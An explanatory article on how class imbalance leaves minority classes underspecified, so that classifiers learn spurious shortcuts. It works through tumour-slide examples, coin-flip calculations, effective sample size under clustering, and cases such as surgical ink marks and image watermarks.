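# Class Imbalance, Underspecified Minority Classes and Spurious Shortcuts in Classifiers

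## What it means for a rare class to be underspecified

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Developers usually build one by collecting labelled examples and using a training procedure to search for a rule that reproduces the labels. Class imbalance means that one class has far fewer examples than another, which is common in medicine and other fields where the cases of interest are rare. One problem it causes is that the few examples of the rare class may not be enough to define the class, so training produces a rule based on an irrelevant feature that those examples happen to share.

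Take a detector for tumours in microscope slides of stained tissue. Its developers have 100 slides with a tumour and 3,000 without. At least three rules label all 3,100 slides correctly:

- The slide contains cancer cells.
- The slide has a slightly reddish tint. All 100 tumour slides came from one cancer centre whose stain runs red, and all 3,000 tumour-free slides came from other hospitals.
- A weighted sum of several thousand faint texture measurements comes out above zero. None of the measurements has anything to do with cancer, but the sum happens to be positive on these 100 slides and negative on the rest.

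The texture rule is the easiest of the three to obtain, even though it sounds contrived. A system of equations with more unknowns than equations usually has infinitely many solutions. Similarly, a rule with more adjustable weights than training examples can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones, and a small modern image network has about 11 million weights. By contrast, a single visible oddity such as a tissue fold is very unlikely to appear by chance on all 100 tumour slides and no others. If there were only four or five tumour slides, a fold on each would be a much smaller coincidence.

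The minority class is the class with few training examples, and its examples are called positives. Examples of the majority class are called negatives. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, write n for the number of positives and k for the imbalance ratio, the number of negatives per positive, so a dataset has nk negatives. Here n is 100 and k is 30, as in one of their experiments on tumour images.

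In this example, cancer cells are the causal feature, the property that makes a slide belong to its class. Other papers call this the "core", "invariant", "relevant" or "intended" feature. The reddish tint is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. Many papers call it a Clever Hans solution, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was watching the questioners' faces.

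Which features count as causal depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Someone sorting the birds by anatomy should ignore the background, but someone sorting them by habitat should use it. The images do not show which task is intended. Likewise, the developers of the tumour detector know that they do not want a red-stain detector, but the training procedure receives only slides and labels.

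A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as a tumour slide from another hospital or a tumour-free slide with the reddish tint. In principle, one is enough to rule out the shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes an imagined dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both get every photograph right, but the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert shows which one is wanted.

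### Two meanings of "underspecified"

Hackstein and Bender apply the term "underspecified" to a class, arguing that the minority class often comes with too little data to model what its members have in common. Let F be all the rules that the classifier could implement, and let D be the training examples. The rules in F that label every example in D correctly form a set that older work calls the version space. The class is underspecified if the rules in this set give different labels to new inputs. The cell rule, the tint rule and the texture rule are all in the version space.

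D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term "underspecified" to a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a finished and tested classifier. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data, the test examples that come from the same source as the training data but are kept out of training. Formally, each rule f has a risk R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], its average loss ℓ over inputs X and labels Y from the training source, and the pipeline cannot distinguish between rules whose risk is close to the minimum. D'Amour and colleagues showed that changing only the random seed of a training run could produce classifiers with matching held-out scores but quite different behaviour elsewhere.

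The tumour case shows how the two meanings differ. Suppose the developers hold out another 20 tumour slides and 600 tumour-free slides from the same hospitals. The texture rule does no better than guessing on them, because it worked only by chance on the slides it was fitted to. The tint rule and the cell rule both classify all 620 correctly. So the texture rule is a symptom of an underspecified class only, while the tie between the tint and cell rules makes the pipeline underspecified too. Collecting more slides from the same hospitals would eliminate the texture rule and every rule like it, but it would not break the tie, however many slides were added.

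Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, within those the rules that also pass a held-out test, and within those the rule that the developers intended. Their toy task is to tell stars from moons in images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and location all work as rules on both the training data and the held-out test. People use shape, but the simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

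Researchers use "underspecified" loosely. Lee and colleagues apply it to datasets, which sounds like Hackstein and Bender's meaning, but their formal definition covers all the rules with low expected loss over the whole source distribution, which is much closer to D'Amour's. A small n also makes the two meanings harder to tell apart in practice. With 20 tumour slides in the held-out set, each slide accounts for five percentage points of the detection rate, so a rule that succeeds partly by luck may still appear to perform well.

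### Chance correlation and collection bias

The texture rule relies on a chance correlation, an association that exists only in the sample drawn and fades in a fresh one. The tint rule relies on collection bias, an association that comes from how people gathered the slides and will persist in any fresh sample they gather the same way. More tumour slides from the cancer centre therefore help against chance correlations but not against the tint. To address the tint, the developers need slides from somewhere else.

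Papers that do not separate chance correlations from systematic ones can seem to contradict each other. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) write that features which accidentally go with one class are a danger mainly in small datasets and matter little in large ones. Geirhos and colleagues write that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Hägele and colleagues are right about their example of tissue folds and tears that match a class by luck, but their experiment used a systematic correlation. They painted a 5-by-5-pixel square into the corner of every cancer image, and the classifier scored 100% on test images by using the square. The result would have been the same with a thousand times more images marked in the same way.

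Some spurious features reflect real associations in the world rather than chance or careless collection. Immune cells often gather in and around tumours, so a classifier may learn to look for them instead of cancer cells. Hägele and colleagues expect this to be worse if the tumour-free slides rarely contain immune cells. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such associations world-induced and contrasts them with sampling-induced ones, which correspond to collection bias. Both kinds persist as more data is collected. The survey's scheme leaves out chance correlations because it assumes that a finite sample reflects its source without error, an assumption that is badly wrong for a class with very few examples.

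Collection bias can make a shortcut score higher than the intended rule instead of tying with it. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that the doctor may be using information that is not in the photograph. A classifier that uses the ink can then beat any classifier that ignores it, on both training and held-out data. They call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, in which a good rule exists that scores just as well as the shortcut. The tumour detector is underspecified if cancer cells are plainly visible on every tumour slide, because the cell rule and the tint rule then score equally well. If a few slides are too blurred to read, the tint adds information and the tint rule scores higher.

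### Minority class and minority group

Much of the research on shortcuts concerns minority groups, which are easy to confuse with minority classes. A group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature. The standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train classifiers to recognise blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because most of the blond celebrities are women. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the number of training images in each group:

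| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |

Blond people are the minority class, with about 5.7 negatives for each positive, and blond men are a minority group within that class. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on these images in the standard way. The classifier labelled 94.8% of test images correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the group where it did worst. This second figure, the worst-group accuracy, is the usual measure of reliance on shortcuts.

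A minority group and a minority class can each occur without the other. MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has three classes of almost exactly equal size, but only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs combine the label "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) with a negation word. It therefore has a tiny minority group and no minority class. The 24,267 blond celebrities are a minority by ratio, but they are not a small sample. A shortage of positives leaves a class underspecified in Hackstein and Bender's sense, but a lopsided ratio alone does not.

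The counterexamples to a shortcut are the members of the minority groups, and a class with few examples can easily contain none. For example, men make up 5.7% of the blond celebrities in CelebA. A random sample of 100 blond celebrities would contain about six men, but a random sample of ten would contain none more than half the time. In the tumour case, the table's cell for tumour slides without the tint is empty. LaBonte and colleagues call this situation complete correlation and warn that their findings would probably not carry over to it, because their methods need at least some minority-group examples.

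### The familiar complaint about imbalance

Most introductions to class imbalance warn that high accuracy can hide a failure to detect the rare class, which is a separate problem from underspecification. A classifier that always answers "no tumour" finds no tumours, yet it is right on 3,000 of the 3,100 slides, or 96.8%, and would score 99% with 99 negatives per positive. The usual solution is a better metric. Balanced accuracy, for instance, averages the shares of positives and negatives that the classifier gets right, so always answering "no" scores only 50%, as *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) explains.

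A better metric does not reveal the problem with the tint rule. The rule finds every tumour and raises no false alarms, both in the training data and on held-out slides from the same hospitals, so its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 100%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that keeps the two problems apart. They describe an input x by its core features c and its other attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label y as a product of three factors:

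P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The factor P(y) is how common the class is. The usual complaint about class imbalance concerns this factor, since a rare class starts with a low probability and the classifier therefore leans towards "no". Spurious correlation enters through the middle factor, which compares how often an attribute appears with a particular label to how often it appears regardless of the label, given the same core features. If the core features completely determine the label, the middle factor equals 1 for the correct label, and an attribute such as the tint adds no information. A trained classifier may still rely on the tint, because the training data do not mark which features are core.

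### From few examples to failure

Having few positives leads to failure only if several other conditions also hold. With few positives, many rules fit the training data, but the finished classifier can implement only one. The learning method's inductive bias determines which one. This bias consists of the network's design, the training procedure and every other built-in assumption that favours one rule over others that fit equally well. If it favours a rule based on cancer cells, the surplus of fitting rules does no harm. If it favours one based on the tint, the detector still works on slides from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but it fails on a tumour slide from a hospital with a different stain.

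*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows how complete that last step can be. It trained image classifiers on data with known spurious features and tuned them by held-out accuracy. In one case, the classifiers were almost always right on test images where the spurious feature matched the label and almost always wrong where it did not. Many classifiers had still labelled even the minority groups perfectly on the training images, because they had memorised the individual counterexamples and used the shortcut for everything else.

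## How irrelevant features match a handful of examples by chance

The texture rule in the tumour example works only because thousands of irrelevant measurements, in combination, happen to match the labels of the training slides. Hackstein and Bender use a toy model to show how such coincidences depend on the number of positives. Each example has a causal feature, which always matches the label, and an irrelevant feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the label. If the irrelevant feature happens to take the same value on every positive, it appears to be characteristic of the class.

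All n positives have the value 1 with probability (1/2)^n, and all have the value 0 with the same probability. Adding the two gives

P(same value on all n positives) = 2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n)

Suppose an irrelevant binary feature is equally likely to take either value, independently in each example. The probability that it has the same value in every positive example is 1 with one positive, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. Each additional positive halves the probability.

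A single coin-flip feature is therefore not much of a danger once there are ten positives. But a photograph or a tissue slide has a huge number of irrelevant features, and any of them could match. If there are m features, the expected number that take the same value on all the positives is m × 2^(1−n):

| Positives (n) | Expected matches among 1,000 features | Expected matches among 1,000,000 features |
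|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | 62,500 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,950 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

The expected number of these coincidences falls to one when n is about 1 + log₂ m. Ten more positives can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in features, which is why the coincidences mainly affect classes with a handful of examples.

The table counts only perfect matches, but a classifier can also use a feature that matches most of the positives. With 10,000 coin-flip features and 20 positives, the expected number of perfect matches is only 0.02, yet about four features will take the same value on at least 18 of the 20.

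### Single cues and combinations

To work as a shortcut on its own, a coin-flip feature must also take the opposite value on every negative. With n positives and k negatives per positive, the dataset has n(k+1) examples, so the probability of perfect separation is 2^(1−n(k+1)). With five positives and five negatives, this is 1/512, and about two out of 1,000 features would separate the classes. With five positives and 1,000 negatives, it is about 1 in 10^302, too small for any realistic number of features to be likely to include one that separates the classes. A feature that has the same value on all five positives by chance will also have that value on about half of the negatives.

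Combinations of cues are much harder to rule out. With five positives, 1,000 negatives and 1,000 independent coin-flip features, about 62 of the features take the same value on all five positives. A rule can use any 20 of those 62 and label an example positive exactly when all 20 have the values they have on the five positives. This rule labels the five positives correctly by construction. A negative matches on all 20 features with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million, so the rule has a 99.9% chance of labelling all 1,000 negatives correctly. There are about 9 × 10^15 ways to pick 20 features out of 62, and nearly all of the resulting rules fit the training data perfectly.

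A new positive also has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, because none of the features is related to the class. So each of these rules misses almost every new positive but correctly classifies almost every new negative.

Separating the classes with irrelevant features stops working quite suddenly as n, the number of positives, grows. With ten positives, only about two of 1,000 features would match all of them by chance, and a rule that required both would still accept a quarter of the negatives. Adding negatives is less effective, because a rule can exclude twice as many by requiring one more matching feature.

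It is fair to count rules that check for 20 exact values, even though nobody sets out to train such a classifier, because a weighted sum can do the same job. If each of the 20 features is coded as 1 when it has the value seen on the positives and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 19.5 on their sum accepts only examples that match on all 20. Most classifiers use a weighted sum in their final step, and it can also use partial matches, which makes it more flexible than the 20-feature rule.

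In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) work out how many features a weighted sum needs to separate two classes. They study logistic regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum to yes-or-no labels, with features that follow a bell curve. An older result by Thomas Cover covers the case where the labels are split evenly and are unrelated to the features. In large datasets, a sum that separates the classes almost certainly exists if there are more than half as many features as examples, and almost certainly does not if there are fewer. Candès and Sur prove that uneven splits have a similar but lower threshold, which is 0.255 features per example for a nine-to-one split. In their simulations with 4,000 examples at this ratio, the classes were never separable below 0.24 features per example and always separable above 0.28.

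For 100 tumour slides and 3,000 tumour-free slides, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.12, so about 380 irrelevant measurements are enough for some weighted sum to label all 3,100 slides correctly. If the slides were split evenly, it would take 1,550. In the tumour example, several thousand measurements were available for the texture rule. ResNet18, the small image network that Hackstein and Bender trained, passes 512 features to its final layer, which is also a weighted sum. Even if all 512 were irrelevant to cancer, that layer could probably still separate the slides, though the threshold is only a guide because real features do not follow a bell curve exactly.

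### Chance differences between class averages

Most irrelevant features, such as brightness or grain, vary continuously, so they usually match the labels only to some degree. The average of such a feature over the positive examples will differ a little from its average over the negatives by chance.

Suppose that each feature has the same true mean in both classes and a standard deviation of 1. The average over n positives has a variance of 1/n, and the average over nk negatives has a variance of 1/(nk). The variances of independent averages add up, so the standard error of the difference between them, its typical size by chance, is

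√(1/n + 1/(nk))

Adding negatives shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first, so the standard error cannot fall below 1/√n.

If a training procedure can choose among many features, the largest difference is the one that matters. For m independent features, it is about √(2 ln m − ln ln m) standard errors by a standard approximation. This factor grows slowly, from 2.8 for 100 features to 4.0 for 10,000 and 5.0 for a million.

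Now take a dataset of 10,000 examples with 10,000 irrelevant features:

| | Standard error | Largest chance difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positives, 9,900 negatives | 0.10 | about 0.4 standard deviations |
| 5,000 positives, 5,000 negatives | 0.02 | about 0.08 standard deviations |

Both datasets have the same number of examples and features, but the largest coincidence is five times as big in the first because one of its averages is computed from only 100 examples.

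A feature whose class averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations is a poor classifier by itself, since a threshold halfway between the averages would be right only about 58% of the time in each class. Adding up many such features works much better. In the dataset with 100 positives, the 100 features with the largest chance differences differ by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. If a rule adds them up, reversing the sign of those that are lower in the positives, the class averages of the total are about 2.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them labels about 93% of the training examples in each class correctly, although every feature is noise. With an even split between the classes, the same method gets only 61%.

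On new examples, this rule would detect about 8% of positives and correctly classify about 92% of negatives. The average over 9,900 negatives is very close to the true mean, so almost the whole gap comes from the 100 positives being unusual by chance. New positives are not unusual in the same way, so the rule treats them like negatives.

Blagus and Lusa (2010), in *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, found this pattern in simulations modelled on gene studies. In one set-up, they generated 80 training examples, eight of them positive, with features unrelated to the class. They kept the 40 features that differed most between the classes and trained several types of classifier on them. One type gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. With uninformative features, it should label about 10% of new examples positive, the share of positives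 in training. But when Blagus and Lusa chose the 40 features from 1,000, it recognised only 2% of new positives, and when they chose from 10,000, practically none. The drop did not occur when they used all the features.

Irrelevant features were only part of the cause. Blagus and Lusa also ran simulations in which every feature differed between the classes, and selecting among them still made the classifiers miss more of the positives, though the effect was smaller. Selection tends to pick features on which the few positives happen to have extreme values, whether those features are causal or spurious.

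### The maximum spurious correlation

Jianqing Fan, a statistician at Princeton, and several co-authors have studied this problem using the maximum spurious correlation, which is the highest correlation that a target can reach with any combination of irrelevant features. It depends on the number of examples, the number of features available and the number that the rule may combine.

Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, simulated 60 examples with 800 or 6,400 independent features, so all the true correlations were zero. They took the first feature as the target, found its highest correlation with any other feature, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median highest correlation, calculated from the theoretical distribution, is about 0.42 with 800 features and about 0.48 with 6,400. The correlation was much higher when they combined the best four features. They write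 that if the target were a gene responsible for a disease, researchers could not use the data to distinguish it from four irrelevant genes.

*Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* (Fan, Guo and Hao, 2010) gives the maximum for a single feature as roughly √(2 ln m / N), where m is the number of features and N is the total number of examples. The number of examples matters much more than the number of features, which enters only through its logarithm. This is why eight times as many features made so little difference in the simulation above.

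Chance correlations can also lead a model to select an irrelevant feature over a relevant one. Fan, Guo and Hao describe a target that equals 2 times one feature, plus 0.3 times a second feature, plus noise. If an irrelevant feature happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise, it can be more likely to be selected than the second feature. In the same way, a classifier could select a coincidental feature over a faint but genuine sign of a rare disease.

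Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, propose a test for such chance matches. It keeps the real features but replaces the target with random numbers, then searches for the s features whose weighted sum correlates best with those numbers. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how well s features can fit by luck alone. The real fit counts as better than chance only if it beats 90% or 95% of the random ones. Because it uses the real features, the test accounts for the correlations between them.

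They applied it to gene activity in 90 people, measured with 47,292 other probes, and tried to predict the activity of a gene called CHRNA6. The lasso, a common method that fits a weighted sum while setting most weights to zero, selected 25 probes. The fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, which sounds excellent. These are some of their results for smaller selections:

| Probes used | Correlation achieved | Median by chance | 90th percentile by chance |
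|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 23 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Only the two-probe and three-probe selections pass. When a rule can use 14 probes, random numbers typically give a correlation of 0.97.

A useful rule can still fail the test. The test is strict because its benchmark comes from a search for the best possible fit, while the lasso is designed to fit less closely. The same paper includes simulations with 400 features, four of which affected the target. With 100 examples, between 40% and 70% of the simulated datasets failed the test despite the real signal, depending on how strongly the features overlapped. With 160 examples, about 3% to 20% failed.

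*Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) extends the test to yes-or-no labels, which is closer to the minority-class problem. Its example uses 246 patients from German trials for neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue. Of these, 56 are positives and 190 are negatives, and each patient has 10,707 gene measurements.

The lasso selected 40 genes under ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest. Their fit was no better than the best that 40 genes could achieve by chance, and the largest selection that beat its chance benchmark had 17 genes. Some of the extra genes may still have carried real information, because the cross-validated error kept falling, from 0.89 with 17 genes to 0.83 with 40. The benchmark also assumes that both labels are equally likely under chance, which does not suit labels split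 56 to 190.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a feature is causal either, because the test rules out only a chance match. The reddish tint in the tumour example would pass easily, since it matches all 3,100 labels.

### What the coin-flip model leaves out

Real features depend on one another. Neighbouring patches of a slide, for instance, tend to have similar colours. The expected number of matches, m × 2^(1−n), stays the same, but the matches come in clumps, which weakens the 20-feature rule. Suppose the 1,000 features are really 100 features recorded ten times each. About six of the 100 will match on all five positives. Even if a rule requires all six and every copy of them, about one negative in 64 will still pass, or 16 of every 1,000 negatives.

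Overlap between features matters less for the other results. The largest chance difference depends on the logarithm of m, so reducing 1,000 features to 100 lowers it only from 3.4 to 2.8 standard errors. In one simulation in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan and colleagues set the correlation among half of 1,000 features to 0.8, and the maximum spurious correlation changed little. Candès and Sur's threshold does not depend on the correlations, as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others.

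Deep networks depart further from the model because they build features during training instead of searching a fixed list, so m has no obvious value. A network may build a feature that fits the positives when no existing feature does, which could make chance matches more common than the model predicts. But the model counts all the rules that fit, and training may never reach most of them.

Chance matches also tend to disappear on fresh data. A coin-flip feature that matched five positives has only a 1 in 32 chance of matching the next five. Fan and colleagues correct their estimates of noise by selecting features on one half of the data and refitting the weights on the other half, where the chance correlations mostly vanish.

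A classifier must be tested on data that played no part in building it, including the choice of features. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation with 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes each, split arbitrarily into two classes of ten. In 98.2% of the simulated datasets, the classifier made no errors on the profiles used to build it. When each profile was held out in turn for testing, but the genes had been chosen using all 20, 90.2% of the datasets still showed no errors. When the held-out profile was also excluded from the choice of genes, the median rose to 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would give. But individual datasets ranged from 0 to 20 errors, so even a proper test can mislead with so few examples.

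The last limitation is that rare cues, such as watermarks, are unlikely to appear on every positive by chance. If a cue appears on a fraction q of all images, the probability that all n positives have it is q^n. For a watermark on 1% of images and five positives, that is one in ten billion. Even with a million such cues, the chance that any of them appears on all five is only 1 in 10,000.

Rare cues can still let a classifier fit the positives one at a time. If there are 10,000 possible irrelevant features and each appears on one image in 1,000, a typical positive has about ten of them, and three or four of those will be absent from all 1,000 negatives. A rule that lists one such feature for each of the five positives, and accepts any image with at least one of them, will usually fit the training data perfectly. This rule memorises the positives and would recognise about 0.5% of new ones.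 There is some evidence that networks pick up cues from single images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports an experiment that added an irrelevant pattern to training images of one class. Altering a single image out of 60,000 could be enough to raise the network's measured reliance on the pattern significantly.

Hackstein and Bender mention copyright tags as a cue that adding negatives may not rule out, because so few negatives have one. Their coin-flip model does not explain why the positives have the tag. If all of them have it, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and it is much more likely that the positives came from the same source.

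## Why the examples of a rare class often share a background

In the tumour example, a single cancer centre supplied all 100 tumour slides. Real datasets are often lopsided in this way because rare cases are concentrated in particular places, such as specialist clinics, and people who need many of them go there. Common cases are found everywhere. A class also cannot have more sources than examples, which limits how varied the sources of a rare class can be.

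*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) describes an extreme case in which 515 patients from 15 clinical sites in the United States had 447 different diagnoses, 411 of which occurred in only one patient. A classifier for one of these 411 diagnoses would have a single positive example from a single clinic, so every quirk of that clinic's records would match the label perfectly. The problem is milder in photographs. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that the few images of a rare class often share a setting, such as the ocean behind speedboats.

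The coin-flip calculations treated every positive as an independent draw. Slides from one hospital share a stain, a scanner and laboratory procedures, so they are not independent, and 100 of them contain less information than 100 slides from 100 hospitals.

### How much 100 positives are worth

Statisticians have the same problem when they sample patients from clinics or, as in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, animals from farms. They measure the similarity within a source by the intra-cluster correlation r, the share of a feature's total variance that lies between sources. It is 0 if examples from one source are no more alike than examples from different sources, and 1 if all the examples from a source are identical. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the factor by which clustering inflates the sample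 that a study needs as 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of examples per source. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (b − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Take a feature with variance 1. The sum of its values over the b examples from one source has variance b + b(b − 1)r, because each example has covariance r with each of the other b − 1. There are n/b independent sources, so the average over all n examples has variance (1 + (b − 1)r)/n. An average over n/(1 + (b − 1)r) independent examples would have the same variance.

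Suppose that the 100 tumour slides came from four hospitals, 25 from each. If r is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, and the slides are worth 100/13, or about 7.7 independent ones. The table compares this with two larger efforts:

| Correlation within a hospital (r) | 100 slides from 4 hospitals | 1,000 slides from 4 hospitals | 100 slides from 20 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
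| 0.1 | 29 | 39 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 33 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

When r is 0.5, collecting ten times as many slides from the same four hospitals raises the effective number only from 7.7 to 8.0. That number cannot exceed the number of sources divided by r. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring more than one member of a cluster has no advantage if all its members are identical.

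Each feature has its own r. The shape of cancer cells varies from patient to patient, so its r may be close to 0, while stain colour may hardly vary within a hospital. The same 100 slides could then count as nearly 100 independent examples for learning what cancer looks like, but only four for learning that stain colour is irrelevant.

The formula assumes that every source supplies the same number of examples, and uneven contributions lower the effective number further. If one hospital supplied 85 of the slides and the other three supplied five each, the effective number for a feature that is constant within a hospital would be about 1.4.

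Clustering among the positives makes irrelevant features more likely to match the label by chance. In the earlier dataset with 100 positives, 9,900 negatives and 10,000 irrelevant features, the largest chance difference between the class averages was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the 100 positives carry only as much information as 7.7 independent examples, that difference grows to about 1.4 standard deviations, even if the negatives come from many independent sources.

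The change is larger for a cue that is constant within a hospital. Suppose each hospital's scanner saves images in one of two file formats, with equal probability. The 100 positive slides come from only four hospitals, so they all have the same format with probability 2^(1−4), or 1/8. If each slide's format were independent, the probability would be less than one in 10^29. Among 1,000 independent cues that are constant within a hospital, about 125 would be the same on every positive slide.

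A single such cue can also separate the classes completely, which was practically impossible when every slide was an independent draw. If the 3,000 tumour-free slides came from six other hospitals, separation depends on ten coin flips, one for each hospital, and has a probability of 1/512. But if they came from the same four hospitals as the tumour slides, the file format could not separate the classes at all, because each hospital's slides would have the same format with or without a tumour.

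Whether such a match is a chance correlation or collection bias depends on what counts as a new sample. The match arose by luck in the choice of hospitals, so it would probably fade in slides from ten new hospitals, but it would persist in new slides from the original ten, no matter how many were collected.

### When no counterexample turns up

A positive that lacks the cue is a counterexample to the shortcut. If a share e of all positives lacks the cue, a sample of n independent positives contains no counterexample with probability

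(1 − e)^n

If 5% of positives lack the cue (e = 5%), the chance that a sample contains none of them is 36% with 20 positives, 8% with 50 and 0.6% with 100. Developers would need 59 positives to have at least a 95% chance of including one without the cue, and 299 if only 1% of positives lacked it.

These figures are too optimistic when the cue depends on the source. Suppose that 5% of hospitals use a stain without the reddish tint, and that each hospital uses the same stain for all its slides. The number of independent draws is then the number of hospitals. A set of 100 tumour slides, 25 from each of four hospitals, has an 81% chance (0.95^4) of containing no counterexamples. Otherwise, it contains at least 25.

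When the positives come from only a few sources, finding no counterexamples is weak evidence that counterexamples are rare. If 100 independent positives all have the cue, the share of positives without it is probably below 3%, since a larger share would have produced at least one counterexample at least 95% of the time. If the positives come from four hospitals and the cue is constant within each, the same reasoning shows only that the share is probably below 53%.

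Adding new hospitals helps against chance similarities between slides and also against cues that are constant within a hospital. Spreading the 100 tumour slides over 20 hospitals would cut the probability that they all share a file format from 1/8 to about one in 500,000, and the probability that they all have the tint from 81% to 36%. Collecting 1,000 slides from the original four hospitals would not lower either probability. The new hospitals should also supply tumour-free slides, because otherwise a network that can recognise each hospital's images could again use the hospital as a shortcut.

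### Missing combinations and structural conflicts

New data sources work best when the shortcut survives only because some combinations of features are missing. D'Amour and colleagues call this a lack of positivity, the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination of features has some probability of occurring. The tumour data violate it because tumour slides without the tint and tumour-free slides with it both have probability zero at the hospitals that supplied the data. Once either combination is added, the tint rule no longer fits the data as well as the cell rule.

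A structural conflict, like the one ink marks create, can remain even when the data include every combination of marking and diagnosis. Suppose doctors mark 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, and some photographs are too ambiguous to diagnose by themselves. The data then include marked moles and unmarked melanomas, but the ink still helps a classifier diagnose the ambiguous photographs. With more data gathered in the same way, the classifier will only estimate this advantage more precisely.

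The two problems differ in their effects and their remedies. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a structural conflict alone would give identically trained classifiers the same defects in use, but the defects they found varied with the random seed. A missing combination calls for examples that contain it, while for structural conflicts D'Amour and colleagues point to methods that use data from several environments to identify which associations stay the same.

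### Three cases from 2017 to 2019

The classifiers in the following cases are now old. The class of interest was probably a minority in every case, but it always had more than a handful of examples.

The ink marks are a real case. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier that had approval as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles and melanomas, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker and photographed them again. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

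| | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles recognised (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 90 |
| With ink | 23 | 49 |
| Cropped | 23 | 104 |

With the ink, false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Because the moles were the same, the ink is very likely the cause, and heat maps of the classifier's decisions also support this. Winkler and colleagues suggest that marks were more common on the melanomas in the training data, but an experiment that varies only the test photographs cannot confirm this. The classifier also did better on the cropped photographs than on the uncropped ones without ink, so something else near the edges, or the closer view, may have mattered.

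D'Amour and colleagues give this as an example of a structural conflict. The classifier is meant to contribute to the judgement that the marks record, so it cannot rely on the marks being present when it is used. The training set is so large that small numbers are an unlikely explanation.

The copyright tags come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs from a well-known image recognition competition. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers gathered the images automatically from Flickr, where the horse pictures very often had a watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the tag in about a fifth of the horse images, usually at the bottom left. They studied a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises local image patterns and feeds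 them into a weighted sum. A horse picture was no longer classified as a horse when they erased the tag, and a picture of a sports car in a meadow was classified as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

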